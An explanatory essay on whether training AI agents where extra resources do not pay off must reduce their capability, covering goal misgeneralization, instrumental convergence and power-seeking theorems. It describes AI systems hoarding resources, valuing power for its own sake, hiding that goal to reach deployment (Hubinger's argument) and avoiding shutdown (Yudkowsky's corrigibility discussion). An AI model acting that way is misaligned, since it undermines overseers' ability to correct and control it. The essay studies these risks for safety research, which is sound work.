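# Must training AI agents where resources do not pay off make them less capable?

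## Why anyone would separate resources from reward in training

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In many tasks, a system scores better if it first gathers resources such as money, tools, computing power or access to other systems. Some AI safety researchers worry that a system trained this way will keep gathering resources even when doing so serves no task. One proposed remedy is to add training tasks in which extra resources do not raise the score. An obvious objection is that resources do help in most situations, so a system that has learned otherwise will be worse at its job.

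### Agents, rewards and the two mixes

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a maze, a computer desktop or a simulated shop, and receives numbers called rewards as it acts. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, formally a function that assigns a probability to every available action in every state of the environment. Training runs the agent through many episodes, each a single attempt at a task from start to finish, and adjusts the policy toward whatever raised the total reward. Developers often discount rewards as well, counting each one for slightly less the later it arrives, so taking longer to finish a task reduces the total even if the agent succeeds.

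The situations in training seldom match the ones an agent meets in use. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) explains that for many applications, nobody can collect training data with the same mix of situations as real use. The training mix is how often each kind of situation occurs in training, and the deployment mix is how often each occurs in use. A policy can have the best possible average performance on one mix and still perform poorly on the other. If a driving agent's training roads were dry 95% of the time, ignoring ice would barely lower its average training performance, but the agent would drive badly in Norway, where icy roads are more common.

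### How a means could become an end

Here, a resource is anything that expands what an agent can do later, including money, tools, compute, access, time and options the agent has kept open. A thing has instrumental value when it helps bring about something else, and intrinsic value when an agent values it for its own sake. Someone saving for a house values money instrumentally, but if they keep hoarding it after buying the house, with nothing in mind to spend it on, they have started to value it intrinsically. For a machine, these terms describe only behavior. An agent values keys intrinsically if it keeps pursuing them where they lead to nothing further, whether or not it feels anything.

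In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that certain intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) later proved related theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

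Bostrom's thesis concerns only instrumental value. An agent that gathers money purely as a means has no reason to gather more once the money stops helping. The training proposal responds to the worry that the means might become an end. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) calls this intrinsification and illustrates it with money. People aren't born wanting money, yet experiments suggest that receiving it activates the reward system in adult brains much as pleasant tastes and smells do. One explanation is that money so often accompanies getting something nice that the brain links the two, until money is enough by itself. Similarly, if gaining power repeatedly coincided with reward for an AI agent, the agent might come to want power for its own sake. Power in this literature means roughly command over resources of every kind. The paper describes the part containing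 this suggestion as its most speculative.

The worry holds even without the analogy with brains, because reward depends on what the agent does and not on why it does it. Suppose that in every training episode more resources mean more reward. One policy might gather resources because it has worked out that they will help, and another because gathering them is its goal. Both policies behave the same way and earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor the first. Which one emerges then depends on which is easier for the network to learn.

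The goal an agent learns may well be harmless. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) lists a drive to accumulate resources among the goals that a future AI that does research might end up with, but also gives reasons for doubt. Such a drive is rather specific, and many other things correlate with reward in training. One of them is the goal the developers intended, so the agent might learn that instead. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that proxies (goals that merely correlate with reward in training) would feature prominently in such a system, and two colleagues gave 80% and 50%. These are guesses by people who call themselves extremely uncertain, and they cover all proxies, not just resources.

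Valuing a means even slightly for its own sake can do a lot of damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, using an environment with three states. The agent starts in a waiting state with a reward of 0, where each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε. It then passes through a middle state with a reward of −1 and reaches a goal with a reward of M, after which it returns to the start. An agent that always tries to move on earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step, or about 0.97 when M is 100 and ε is 0.01.

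If the reward function is altered to give the agent 5 for each step in the middle state, a twentieth of the goal's value, then moving on earns about 1.03 per step, while staying in the middle state forever earns 5. The agent therefore stays there, and its true average reward is −1, the worst result the environment allows. The example depends on a goal that the agent can reach only rarely and a means that is available at every step. It also depends on a flawed reward function that rewards the means directly. An agent that had acquired the same preference under a faultless reward function would behave just as badly, but the theorem gives no reason to think that any agent would acquire it.

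### Keys and chests

That requires an experiment in which the reward is correct but the agent still ends up pursuing the means to it. Langosco and colleagues ran one, using a game that Barnett had suggested in 2019. The agent, a neural network that saw only the pixels on the screen, moved through computer-generated mazes containing keys and chests. It picked up any key it came across. If it reached a chest while holding a key, the chest opened and used up one key. The agent was rewarded for opening chests but not for picking up keys.

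The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. Keys were the bottleneck, so an agent could do very well by grabbing every key and opening chests as it passed them. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, the sensible course is to pick up three keys, open the three chests and leave the other keys behind.

Instead, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last of the chests, though it had no use for half of them. The extra keys added nothing to the episode's reward, and the delay would have lowered the discounted total. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, while chests remained unopened. That is hard to explain as prudent stockpiling, since the agent already had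 those keys.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its reward expressed. They describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, and suggest that keys were easier to learn as a goal because they appear more often than the reward does. They also concede that other goals might fit the behaviour. A fixed habit of dealing with keys first would look much the same as a goal of collecting them, and the difference may not matter much for a small network in a maze. The experiment dates from 2022 and can't be used to estimate how often a large language model would do the same. It does show that a correct reward doesn't prevent goal misgeneralization when the training mix never includes a surplus.

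### From keys to cash

Agents built on language models now work in settings where the resource is money. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model runs a simulated vending machine. Each part of the work is easy, but performance often deteriorates over long runs. The paper also notes that the skills of acquiring capital and managing resources can be used for harm as well as good. *AutoVend* (2026) lists other simulations built around online shops and a supermarket, along with a second Vending-Bench that covers a simulated year and an arena in which several agents run competing machines. These simulations are usually scored by how well the business has done financially by the end, so money is very nearly the score itself, whereas keys only led to a good score.

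These are tests, but developers could also train on tasks like them. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has argued in a forum post that the danger of a model coming to value power for itself is greatest late in training, when developers may be using long tasks that reward power-seeking. He is now less alarmed by an older concern, that a model would pick up an arbitrary goal early in training and behave well to stop further training from changing it. Early on, a language model is still close to what it absorbed from human text, and the goals that come from there look fairly benign. In later training on long tasks, the model could learn to seek power only as a means of doing well at the task, or it could come to value power intrinsically. Hubinger considers the second outcome both natural and plainly catastrophic. A model that wants power in the world has to reach deployment to get it,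 so it has a reason to hide that goal.

Hubinger presented this as a shift of emphasis and allowed that power-seeking as a means to other goals might still be the bigger worry overall. At least one participant in the discussion disagreed even with the shift, replying that a sufficiently capable model could work out at any point that power serves almost any goal, even if no training task had rewarded gaining it.

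Another commenter asked what wanting power means in this argument. An agent might want power only within the episode. For example, it might want as much cash as possible by the end of the simulated year because its score depends on cash. Or it might want power in the long term, beyond any episode. Only the long-term kind gives an agent a motive to game its training by behaving in whatever way gets it deployed with its aims intact. The commenter thought it reasonable to expect that wanting power within episodes could grow into wanting it in the long term, but that is a conjecture about how training generalises. The maze experiment cannot support it, because wanting keys only until the maze ends is a short-term desire.

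### Making the surplus worthless

If the trouble comes from resources always leading to reward in training, a possible remedy is decorrelation, which means setting up training so that gathering resources no longer predicts higher reward. The idea is that more varied training helps an agent distinguish the reward from the things that usually accompany it. Langosco and colleagues found some evidence for this in another game. Their agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and it learned to run there and mostly ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this mistake.

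A later version of the key game shows how training could discourage hoarding resources. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), whose experiments vary how often unusual levels appear in training, uses mazes with up to ten keys and ten chests. In a maze with three keys and ten chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves almost the same as one that values only chests. The key-valuing agent picks up keys a little earlier than it should, then opens chests anyway. In a maze with ten keys and three chests, it makes long detours to collect every key it can reach, so it opens chests later and earns less discounted reward than an agent that takes only three keys. Training can act on that difference in reward, so including enough such mazes should move the policy away from hoarding.

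The first three keys in that maze still earn reward and any further keys earn nothing, so an agent that learned to leave all keys alone would fail here too. If the training works as hoped, the agent learns to stop collecting once it has enough. A counterpart for an office agent might be a job with a generous budget, where the score depends only on the finished work and every hour spent securing more money or wider permissions counts against the agent.

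Real work may seldom resemble such mazes. Budgets run short, spare tools turn out to be useful, and an agent often can't tell beforehand how many keys it will need. If more resources lead to better results in most deployment situations, training the agent on a different mix of situations could make it stop collecting keys too soon and leave chests unopened that it could have opened. The capability cost of decorrelation is how much worse the agent does its intended tasks in deployment than the same agent trained without decorrelation. The question is whether decorrelation must have such a cost.

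## The argument stated premise by premise

Nobody appears to have published the case against decorrelation as a complete argument, though several writers have defended pieces of it. The following is a reconstruction from those pieces:

1. Resources and options help in most environments.
2. So a training mix in which they do not pay off is unrepresentative of deployment.
3. An agent trained on an unrepresentative mix does worse in deployment.
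4. So decorrelation must cost capability.

Steps 1 and 3 are claims about the world, and steps 2 and 4 are inferences. An invented example shows how they fit together. Suppose an office agent can spend an hour asking for a bigger budget before it starts a job. The bigger budget saves three hours of work in 80% of the jobs the agent will do once deployed, and nothing in the other 20%. Asking every time saves a net average of 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4 hours per job.

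Now suppose the developers want full decorrelation, meaning that gathering resources brings no net gain on average across training. They have to cut the share of training jobs in which the money helps from 80% to a third, since 1/3 × 3 − 1 = 0. If they cut it slightly further, an agent that must choose between always asking and never asking does better in training by never asking. In use, that agent would be 1.4 hours slower per job than one that always asked.

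### What each step needs

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) splits Bostrom's thesis into a claim about what would help agents and a claim about what they will pursue. Premise 1 is the first claim. The argument that AI systems will seize power, which Thorstad criticizes, depends on the second. The objection to decorrelation needs only the first, so someone who thinks an AI takeover is far-fetched can still accept the premise that makes the objection work, for example because they believe that money helps in running a business.

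For a similar reason, the objection holds even if instrumental convergence is limited in the way Tarsney (2025) describes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but shows that this idea may predict little about an agent whose goals are unknown, because there is often no way to say which of its options gives it more power. But a developer training an agent to keep accounts knows what the agent is for and can ask directly whether a bigger budget helps with that.

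Premise 1 is true only if the benefits of resources outweigh their drawbacks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that if an agent gains new options for free, and its old ones stay available and keep their value, the best result it can expect cannot get worse, since it can ignore the new options. But resources usually take time or money to get, and some bring constraints and risks. In the office example, asking for money is worthwhile on average only because it takes less than 2.4 hours. If it took three hours, premise 1 would be false for that agent.

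Step 2 follows from there only if "most environments" means most of the situations in the deployment mix. Theorems about power typically average over possible goals or reward functions, and we can't tell from such an average how often an accounting agent will run short of money.

Step 2 also depends on how much the developers change the training mix. If resources pay off on average in deployment, a fully decorrelated mix is unrepresentative by definition, but a milder change could make training more realistic. If the key-collecting agent will sometimes encounter surplus keys in deployment, adding some mazes with surplus keys would make its training more representative. If extra money had helped in every one of the office agent's original training jobs, cutting the share of jobs where it helps to 80% would weaken the link between money and reward and also correct a mistake.

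Premise 3 is false as a general rule. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) shows that a shift in the training mix changes which policy is best only if the agent cannot tell from its observations which kind of situation it is in, or if training leaves out some situations altogether. Otherwise the best policy handles each kind of situation correctly, however often each came up in training. If the office agent's instructions always showed whether the budget was short, it could learn to ask in exactly the jobs where it was, even if they made up only a third of its training. This is why context-specific decorrelation, in which developers make resources worthless only in recognisable kinds of situation, could work. However, the result concerns the best possible policy, and an actual training run may fall short of it.

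The word "must" in step 4 also requires showing that the capability lost through decorrelation always exceeds the capability gained. An agent trained without decorrelation may have faults of its own, such as hoarding useless keys. Decorrelation could make an agent gather too little in some situations and still make it more capable overall by stopping it from gathering too much in others.

### Capability, reward and inclination

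People who say that a training method "costs performance" may have any of three things in mind.

A loss of capability means that the agent does worse at its intended tasks in deployment, and it can happen without a drop in the reward an experiment measures, or the reverse. Suppose a simulated vending business is scored on its final bank balance, while its owner mainly wants a machine that is never empty. An agent that stops accumulating cash once it has enough to restock would score lower but serve the owner just as well. If every test job comes with a generous budget, an agent that has lost the ability to raise money will still score as well as before. Reward during training can also fall because the new tasks offer less to earn. So small measured drops in reward count against the argument only if the tests include jobs where resources matter.

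Training can also change what an agent is inclined to do without changing its abilities. Thorstad observes that money would further many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. These values do not make him less capable. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) makes a related distinction for language models, arguing that whether people can reliably suppress or amplify behaviour such as avoiding shutdown matters more than whether a model can produce it.

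A change in an agent's inclinations can still make its work worse. An office agent that never asks for money it needs will finish late, whether it has lost the ability to ask or only the inclination. One way to tell which is to instruct it to ask when the budget is short. If its performance recovers, it still has the skill, and the only drawback for users is having to give the instruction.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic, doubts that inclination and ability can be separated so cleanly. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that long tasks in a surprising world require both skill at getting around obstacles and a disposition to keep going. On this view, the same mechanisms would make a superhuman system both effective and dangerous, and behavior that looks like power-seeking in one setting would look like "good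 hustle" in another.

If that is right, training away the disposition also removes some of the ability. But the disposition MIRI describes is persistence towards a goal, which is different from attachment to the means of reaching it. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that pursues victory relentlessly and changes its tactics whenever an opponent blocks them. Pieces are a chess player's resources, and Stockfish will give up its queen if that wins the game. A program that valued its queen for its own sake would play worse. Alex Turner, the lead author of the power-seeking theorems, similarly distinguishes an agent that seeks power as part of a larger plan from one that simply seeks it.

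### When gathering means is most of the work

The argument is strongest for open-ended tasks, such as running a firm or a research programme. Collecting keys in a maze takes a few moves, but the head of a firm may spend most of the week securing resources by raising capital, hiring, building up stock and keeping a second supplier in reserve. The head of a laboratory has to secure computing time and equipment before knowing which experiments will need them. A simulated firm in which capital never helped would barely resemble a real one, and an agent trained on it would miss much of the job.

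These tasks also weaken the objection to premise 3 that an agent can recognise its situation. Nobody can tell in January whether the firm will need its cash reserve in June. A common argument in forum discussions of AI is that a long project cannot be planned fully in advance, because each surprising result calls for a different next step and a plan covering every possibility would be too large to write down. The project's leader has to keep replanning, and spare money and open options make that easier. So the agent has to decide how much to hold while it is still uncertain, and in that case the training mix does affect the best decision.

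The essayist Gwern Branwen made much the same point in reply to *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, a post in which Turner suggested that agents might come to seek power for its own sake. Gwern compared savings and a little spare compute to insurance, which usually goes unused but is occasionally vital. He wrote that agents that would not take such precautions "are not good agents for any purpose".

But insurance can also be excessive. A firm that kept raising capital and never started doing business would fail, and another participant in that discussion thought an agent might make this mistake because seeking power had so often worked for it before. The example of the firm is therefore a strong objection to full decorrelation on open-ended tasks, where the agent would learn that reserves are worth nothing on balance, but a much weaker objection to adding enough well-funded projects to show that the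 tenth loan is worth less than the first.

### Who has argued something close

The forum author porby comes nearest to stating the conclusion. porby uses "instrumentality" to mean how much a model takes intermediate steps towards a goal. A model trained only to predict the next word has almost none, because training grades each prediction immediately, while an agent that needs thousands of moves to earn any reward in a game has a lot. porby suggests that training objectives that leave little room for such steps may produce less capable systems than looser objectives would, if developers could specify the looser ones correctly. Since nobody knows how to do that, porby accepts the loss as necessary.

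This only partly supports the objection. Decorrelation changes only which intermediate steps are rewarded, not how many an agent can take, so it is a much lighter restriction than the one porby discusses. porby also remarked that reinforcement learning with too much freedom tended to produce useless systems anyway, in which case restricting it would have sacrificed little capability. That remark predates the long-task training of language models and carries less weight now.

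Alec Harris argues in a forum post of May 2026 that models that have mostly learned to imitate text do not weigh the consequences of their outputs, because their training never rewards one word for making later words easier to predict. Reinforcement learning does reward an action for what it leads to. The tendency to weigh consequences should therefore grow with the share of computing power spent on reinforcement learning, the length of the tasks and the amount of general problem-solving they involve. Harris expects developers to increase all three because the resulting agents are useful, and expects those agents to seek power.

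If Harris is right, the training that makes agents useful also makes them seek power. The objection also needs the premise that their usefulness depends on the power-seeking, because otherwise removing it might not make them less useful. Harris gives no measurement of how much of the usefulness depends on it, and even suggests that generally virtuous behaviour probably does little harm to a model's performance on mathematics problems.

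The best-known similar argument is in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2022. That argument concerns corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't pursue the goal once it is shut down. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would allow its own shutdown without actively trying to bring it about. He compares making a generally intelligent system corrigible to training a system that has learned arithmetic to answer, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555.

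Premise 3 says that training teaches the system something false, which then damages its work. Yudkowsky's argument is similar, but he expects the false sum to break down when the system meets new problems far from its training, while its general ability carries on. The developers would then lose the safety and keep the capability, which is almost the reverse of step 4. Decorrelation reduces capability in the way the objection requires only if the lesson lasts into deployment and does harm there.

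The comparison also fits some kinds of decorrelation better than others. The sum of 222 and 222 is always the same, but the value of a fourth key depends on how many chests are left. An agent that learns to leave the fourth key alone when three chests are left has learned something true. Only training it to leave keys alone everywhere would resemble teaching the false sum.

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, argues on philosophical grounds for a milder conclusion. In this account, once people give a system an end to pursue over a long period in a particular environment, achieving it requires certain conditions, so some instrumental goals come with the task. Fourie concludes that people should manage these goals and not expect technical fixes to eliminate them. But Fourie allows that accidents of training and circumstance can produce similar-looking behaviour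 that the end does not require. Collecting spare keys after the last chest is open looks like such behaviour, which decorrelation is supposed to remove.

### How strong a conclusion

The claim that decorrelation must reduce capability can mean that some loss is unavoidable, that a large loss is likely, or that developers facing competition will refuse to accept the loss. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

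If some loss of capability is unavoidable, then every way of decorrelating resources from reward makes an agent worse at its job. A single counterexample would refute this, such as an agent that can recognise when resources are useless and has had enough training in situations where they are useful. Turner's distinction suggests another possible counterexample, an agent that keeps the skill of gathering resources and loses only its attachment to them.

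A large loss of capability could be likely even if a clever developer could in principle avoid it. Showing that it is likely requires measuring how often resources matter in deployment, how much they help, and how far training departs from those conditions. In the office example, the loss of 1.4 hours per job would fall to 0.2 if money helped in only 40% of real jobs. One agent trained this way with little loss would not refute the claim that a large loss is likely, but repeated small losses on realistic tasks would count against it.

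*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, argues that a much harsher restriction, letting AI systems give advice but never act, makes them much less capable. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the rest of the system can more than double its speed. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent should always do at least as well as an adviser, because it can choose to only advise. The same reasoning seems to favour an agent willing to gather resources, since it can always decline to. But Gwern's argument requires the agent to have enough data to learn when acting does not help, and the key-collecting agent had no such data about surplus keys. By this reasoning, the training that decorrelation adds helps make a flexible agent better than a restricted one.

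The commercial conclusion depends on markets as well as machine learning. *Can we just make it lazy?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies are unlikely to build AI systems that do no more than they have to, because the industry is competitive and customers want systems that put in effort. Harris likewise expects a laboratory that avoids long-task training to lose its lead to one that doesn't, but suggests that the leading laboratory could give up some of its lead to make its systems less power-seeking. How much it could give up depends on how far ahead it is and on what governments require of its rivals. Customers also have some interest in the outcome, since they pay when an agent reserves more computing power than the job needs.

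## Do resources help in most environments?

Premise 1 holds that resources and options help in most environments. The part about free options, that they cannot lower an agent's best result, has a one-line proof. Suppose an agent can choose from a set of plans, A, and then gains a further set, B, free of charge, while every plan in A stays available and keeps its value. Write V(A) for the expected value of the best plan in A. Then

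V(A ∪ B) ≥ V(A),

because the best plan in A is still there to choose. This holds for any goal in any environment.

Tarsney proves somewhat stronger results for agents that maximise expected utility. If one position offers every gamble that another offers, plus some extra ones, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to pick the position with more gambles. If a resource would improve an agent's prospects whatever it wanted, any agent with preferences would strictly prefer to have it. Tarsney suggests money, energy and compute as examples, but admits that treating them this way involves quite a bit of idealisation. Free information is similar, since an agent can always act as if it had never learned it.

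The two sides of the inequality can also be equal. For example, in a maze with three chests, a fourth key gives the agent new things to do, but none of them earns any reward.

### Good to have, but not always worth getting

Resources are seldom free. Let c be everything an agent gives up to get B, including time, effort and missed opportunities, measured in the same units as V. Gathering pays only if

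V(A ∪ B) − V(A) > c.

The left-hand side is never negative, but it could be zero or tiny, so we can't tell from the inequality alone whether gathering resources is worthwhile.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, which tests Bostrom's thesis with decision theory, illustrates this with wealth. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow isn't likely to try to become one, because the time it would take is worth more than the money and the attempt might fail. An agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources on the way, since that would delay the milk. Gallow accepts that some of the things on Bostrom's list would plausibly be useful to have. But power that takes nothing to get is useful only in the sense that free birthday candles are, and being useful in that sense doesn't lead anyone to expect AI systems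 to stockpile candles.

Options can be a burden even after an agent has them. Gallow points out that choosing takes longer when there are more options, and an office agent with forty tools has to work out which to use. Gallow also notes that having more options than others can cause resentment.

Getting resources can also be risky. Tarsney describes an agent that can either stay in its present position or gamble on reaching a stronger one, with probability p of a bad outcome instead. The gamble pays when

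p < (strong − present) / (strong − bad),

where each word stands for the value of that position. With values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0 for the strong, present and bad positions, the agent should accept any risk below 12.5%. If the stronger position is worth only 0.71, it should accept no more than about 1.4%. So an agent may reasonably take some risk to gain resources, but how much depends on what the resources would do for it.

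The inequality also concerns the best plan available, which an actual agent may never find. In an extreme example from Turner and colleagues, one state leads to two end states, and half of the agent's actions lead to each. Another state leads to three, but two of those can each be reached by only one action out of 10^(10^10). An ideal agent has more options in the second state, but an agent that learns by trial and error would discover only one of the three, so the first state is more useful to it in practice.

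### What the theorem about power proves

Turner and colleagues wanted to generalize the free-options inequality to cases where an agent has to choose between different sets of options. They used Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. A reward function attaches a number to each state. They kept the states and actions the same and varied the reward function, so they could ask what would be best for many different goals in one environment.

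They defined the power of a state as how well an ideal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor, which is close to 1 for a patient agent, and V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can expect when it starts in state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction at the front rescales the total so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1, and E is the average over reward functions.

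Suppose a patient agent stands at a fork. The left road leads to room A, and the right road leads to a hall where the agent can choose room B, C or D. Once the agent enters a room, it stays there forever. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the left road has a power of 1/2, which is the average of one such number. The hall has a power of 3/4, which is the average of the highest of three.

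The theorem requires a symmetry in which one branch contains a copy of the other. Here, if we rename room A as room B, everything the agent could do on the left becomes something it could do on the right, and the right branch also has C and D.

Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be placed in the rooms in 24 orders, each giving a different reward function. Each one favours the road to the largest reward, so 6 favour the left road and 18 favour the right. The left road can't have the majority, because swapping the rewards of A and B turns every reward function that favours the left into one that favours the right. The general proof uses the same kind of swap to show that, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one. That is what "most reward functions" means in the theorem, so the majority can be slim.

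One version of the result holds no matter how patient the agent is, but Turner and colleagues say the symmetries it requires are hard to satisfy. Another version applies only to agents that care about their average reward in the long run. It requires symmetry only between the places where the agent could end up, so it covers many more environments. In Pac-Man, for example, one move might get the player killed while the others leave thousands of possible endings open, so most reward functions favour staying alive.

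This proof does not involve money or compute. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents with optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources. They caution that their theorems cover optimal policies in fully observable environments, while trained agents are rarely optimal and often see only part of their surroundings.

The result also depends on the agent being able to choose among its options. If a lottery picked the door in the hall, the right road would be worth the average of its three rooms, and each road would win 12 of the 24 votes. A budget that somebody else spends at random also leaves the agent without a choice.

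Even in this idealised setting, the action that leads to more power can be the wrong choice for most goals. In one of the paper's environments, an agent can move north to a state with a power of 3/4 or northeast to a state with a power of 2/3. Going north keeps open every final outcome that going northeast does, plus one more, but it is the best move for only a third of reward functions. For the others, it is a detour. An office agent makes the same mistake when it secures a larger budget before starting a job it could have finished with the budget it had.

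### From most goals to most environments

The theorem shows that, in a given environment, most reward functions favour the branch with more options. But the objection to decorrelation concerns an agent that already has a particular job, so it depends on how often resources help with that job in the situations where the agent will work.

Resources can help under most reward functions in every environment and still never help a particular agent. For example, a courier might work in buildings laid out like the fork, with one room on the left and three on the right. In each building, three-quarters of the reward functions favour going right. But if the courier delivers only to the records room, which is always on the left, going right never helps it, even though the theorem holds in every building it enters.

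A claim about goals can become one about environments, because shuffling the rewards among the rooms has the same effect as leaving the rewards alone and shuffling the rooms. The records room is on the right in 18 of the 24 possible arrangements of the rooms. So a courier with this one task should go right in most environments, provided that "most environments" means most arrangements, with each counted once.

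But the situations in which people use AI agents aren't random rearrangements of one another. For an accounting agent, a full set of rearrangements would include worlds in which shredding the tax return files it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they give every rearrangement equal weight, though some may be more likely than others, and that developers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also note that most of the reward functions they count for Pac-Man don't resemble the game's actual score. We know from the rules of the game, not from their count, that staying alive helps a player who wants a high score.

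Thorstad raises a similar objection to using the theorem to predict behaviour. An agent acts on the values it has, and what it would do if those values were rearranged matters only if it could easily have had the rearranged values. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values of those two outcomes gives a valid reward function, but not one that Thorstad could easily have had. Similarly, a developer who trains an agent to do accounts does not choose the task at random.

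The theorem is more useful when an agent has to prepare before it knows what its task will be. A general-purpose assistant, for example, may get very different requests from different users. In that case, the many goals in the theorem can stand for the jobs that might come up, and power is a reasonable measure of how well prepared the agent is. The jobs still have to be spread fairly evenly over the possible outcomes, because if nearly every user wants the same thing, the agent should prepare for that instead.

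Even in this favourable case, each extra option soon adds little. Suppose an agent can unlock rooms before it learns what the next job is, and each room's value for that job is a random number between 0 and 1. With n rooms unlocked, the best one has an expected value of n/(n + 1). A second room adds 1/6 to that, a third adds 1/12, a fourth adds 1/20 and a tenth adds only 1/110. If unlocking each room reduces the agent's reward by 0.06, the agent should stop at three, because each further room would add less than that.

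Whether resources help in "most environments" depends on how we count environments. Gallow finds it natural to spread probabilities over an agent's possible desires, but knows of no natural way to do so over all the decisions an agent might face. That is a serious gap in a purely philosophical thesis about intelligent agents, but a developer can take the missing probabilities from the deployment mix. If an agent will handle invoices for dentists, we can look at how often those invoices require more money, time or access than the agent starts with. The evidence for premise 1 is then specific to that deployment.

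### Counting options and ranking them

Counting can also mislead because the count depends on how finely we divide up the world. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

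The same trick works at the fork if we replace room A with four rooms that differ only in which sheep the agent counts. The left road now leads to four rooms and the right road to three, so if all seven rewards differ, the left road is best for 4/7 of the arrangements. The majority has flipped even though hardly anything of substance has changed. The obvious reply is that a sensible agent would value the four sheep rooms about equally, and Thorstad has considerable sympathy for it. But this reply depends on what the rooms are worth to the agent, so it is no longer a counting argument. Similarly, listing everything an accounting agent could buy with a larger budget doesn't show that the budget helps the agent.

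Gallow instead imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires, which may include desires about how it reaches an outcome. In a single choice between two acts, these desires are equally likely to favour either one. A bias appears when one choice leads to another. Suppose the agent is offered a different prize every day for ten days, and taking a prize ends the game. The first prize has only a one-in-ten chance of being the one it likes best, so it will probably wait.

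Gallow finds two other biases, towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires, but none towards acquiring resources. A bias towards further choices is different from a bias towards resources. In Gallow's example, an agent is repeatedly offered a round of Russian roulette. Declining ends the game, while surviving a round brings another choice. All else equal, the agent is more likely to play, because only playing can lead to more choices. An agent that cared about keeping its resources or staying alive would decline.

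This does little to weaken premise 1, because an accounting agent's job is not a random desire. Sharadin (2024) argues that instrumental convergence arguments lose their support once we spell out what it means to promote a goal. But that argument is directed against the conclusion that humanity is in danger, which the objection to decorrelation does not need.

Tarsney's objection concerns how to rank options by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it pick a favourite, which then has a probability of 3/12, while the other nine have 1/12 each. It isn't obvious which position is more powerful.

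An agent that likes nine of the outcomes and wants to avoid the tenth should rule out the tenth. It is then certain to get something it likes, whereas picking a favourite would give it only an 11/12 chance. An agent that wants just one of the outcomes does better by picking a favourite, which gives it a 1/4 chance of success instead of 1/9. No ranking of the two positions suits both agents. Tarsney uses a case like this to prove that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

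The value of real resources also depends on the goal. A cash reserve protects a firm against its worst months, while a specialised machine makes one good result more likely, so a firm that can afford only one must choose according to its aims. Tarsney thinks this limits what we can infer from instrumental convergence about agents in a world like ours, where nobody comes close to absolute power. An agent with a good chance of near-absolute power would be an exception, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. That exception matters for arguments about AI takeover, but few office agents have such a chance.

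### Does the result survive training?

So far, the goals have been drawn from everything an agent could possibly want. Training narrows that range because it favours agents whose behaviour earns reward. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) show in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* that, under some simplifying assumptions, trained agents still tend to seek power.

They define the training-compatible goal set as every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, this set includes a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end. They assume the agent learns one goal from the set at random. Then they put it in a new situation where one action shuts it down and the others give it access to n states that it can return to repeatedly.

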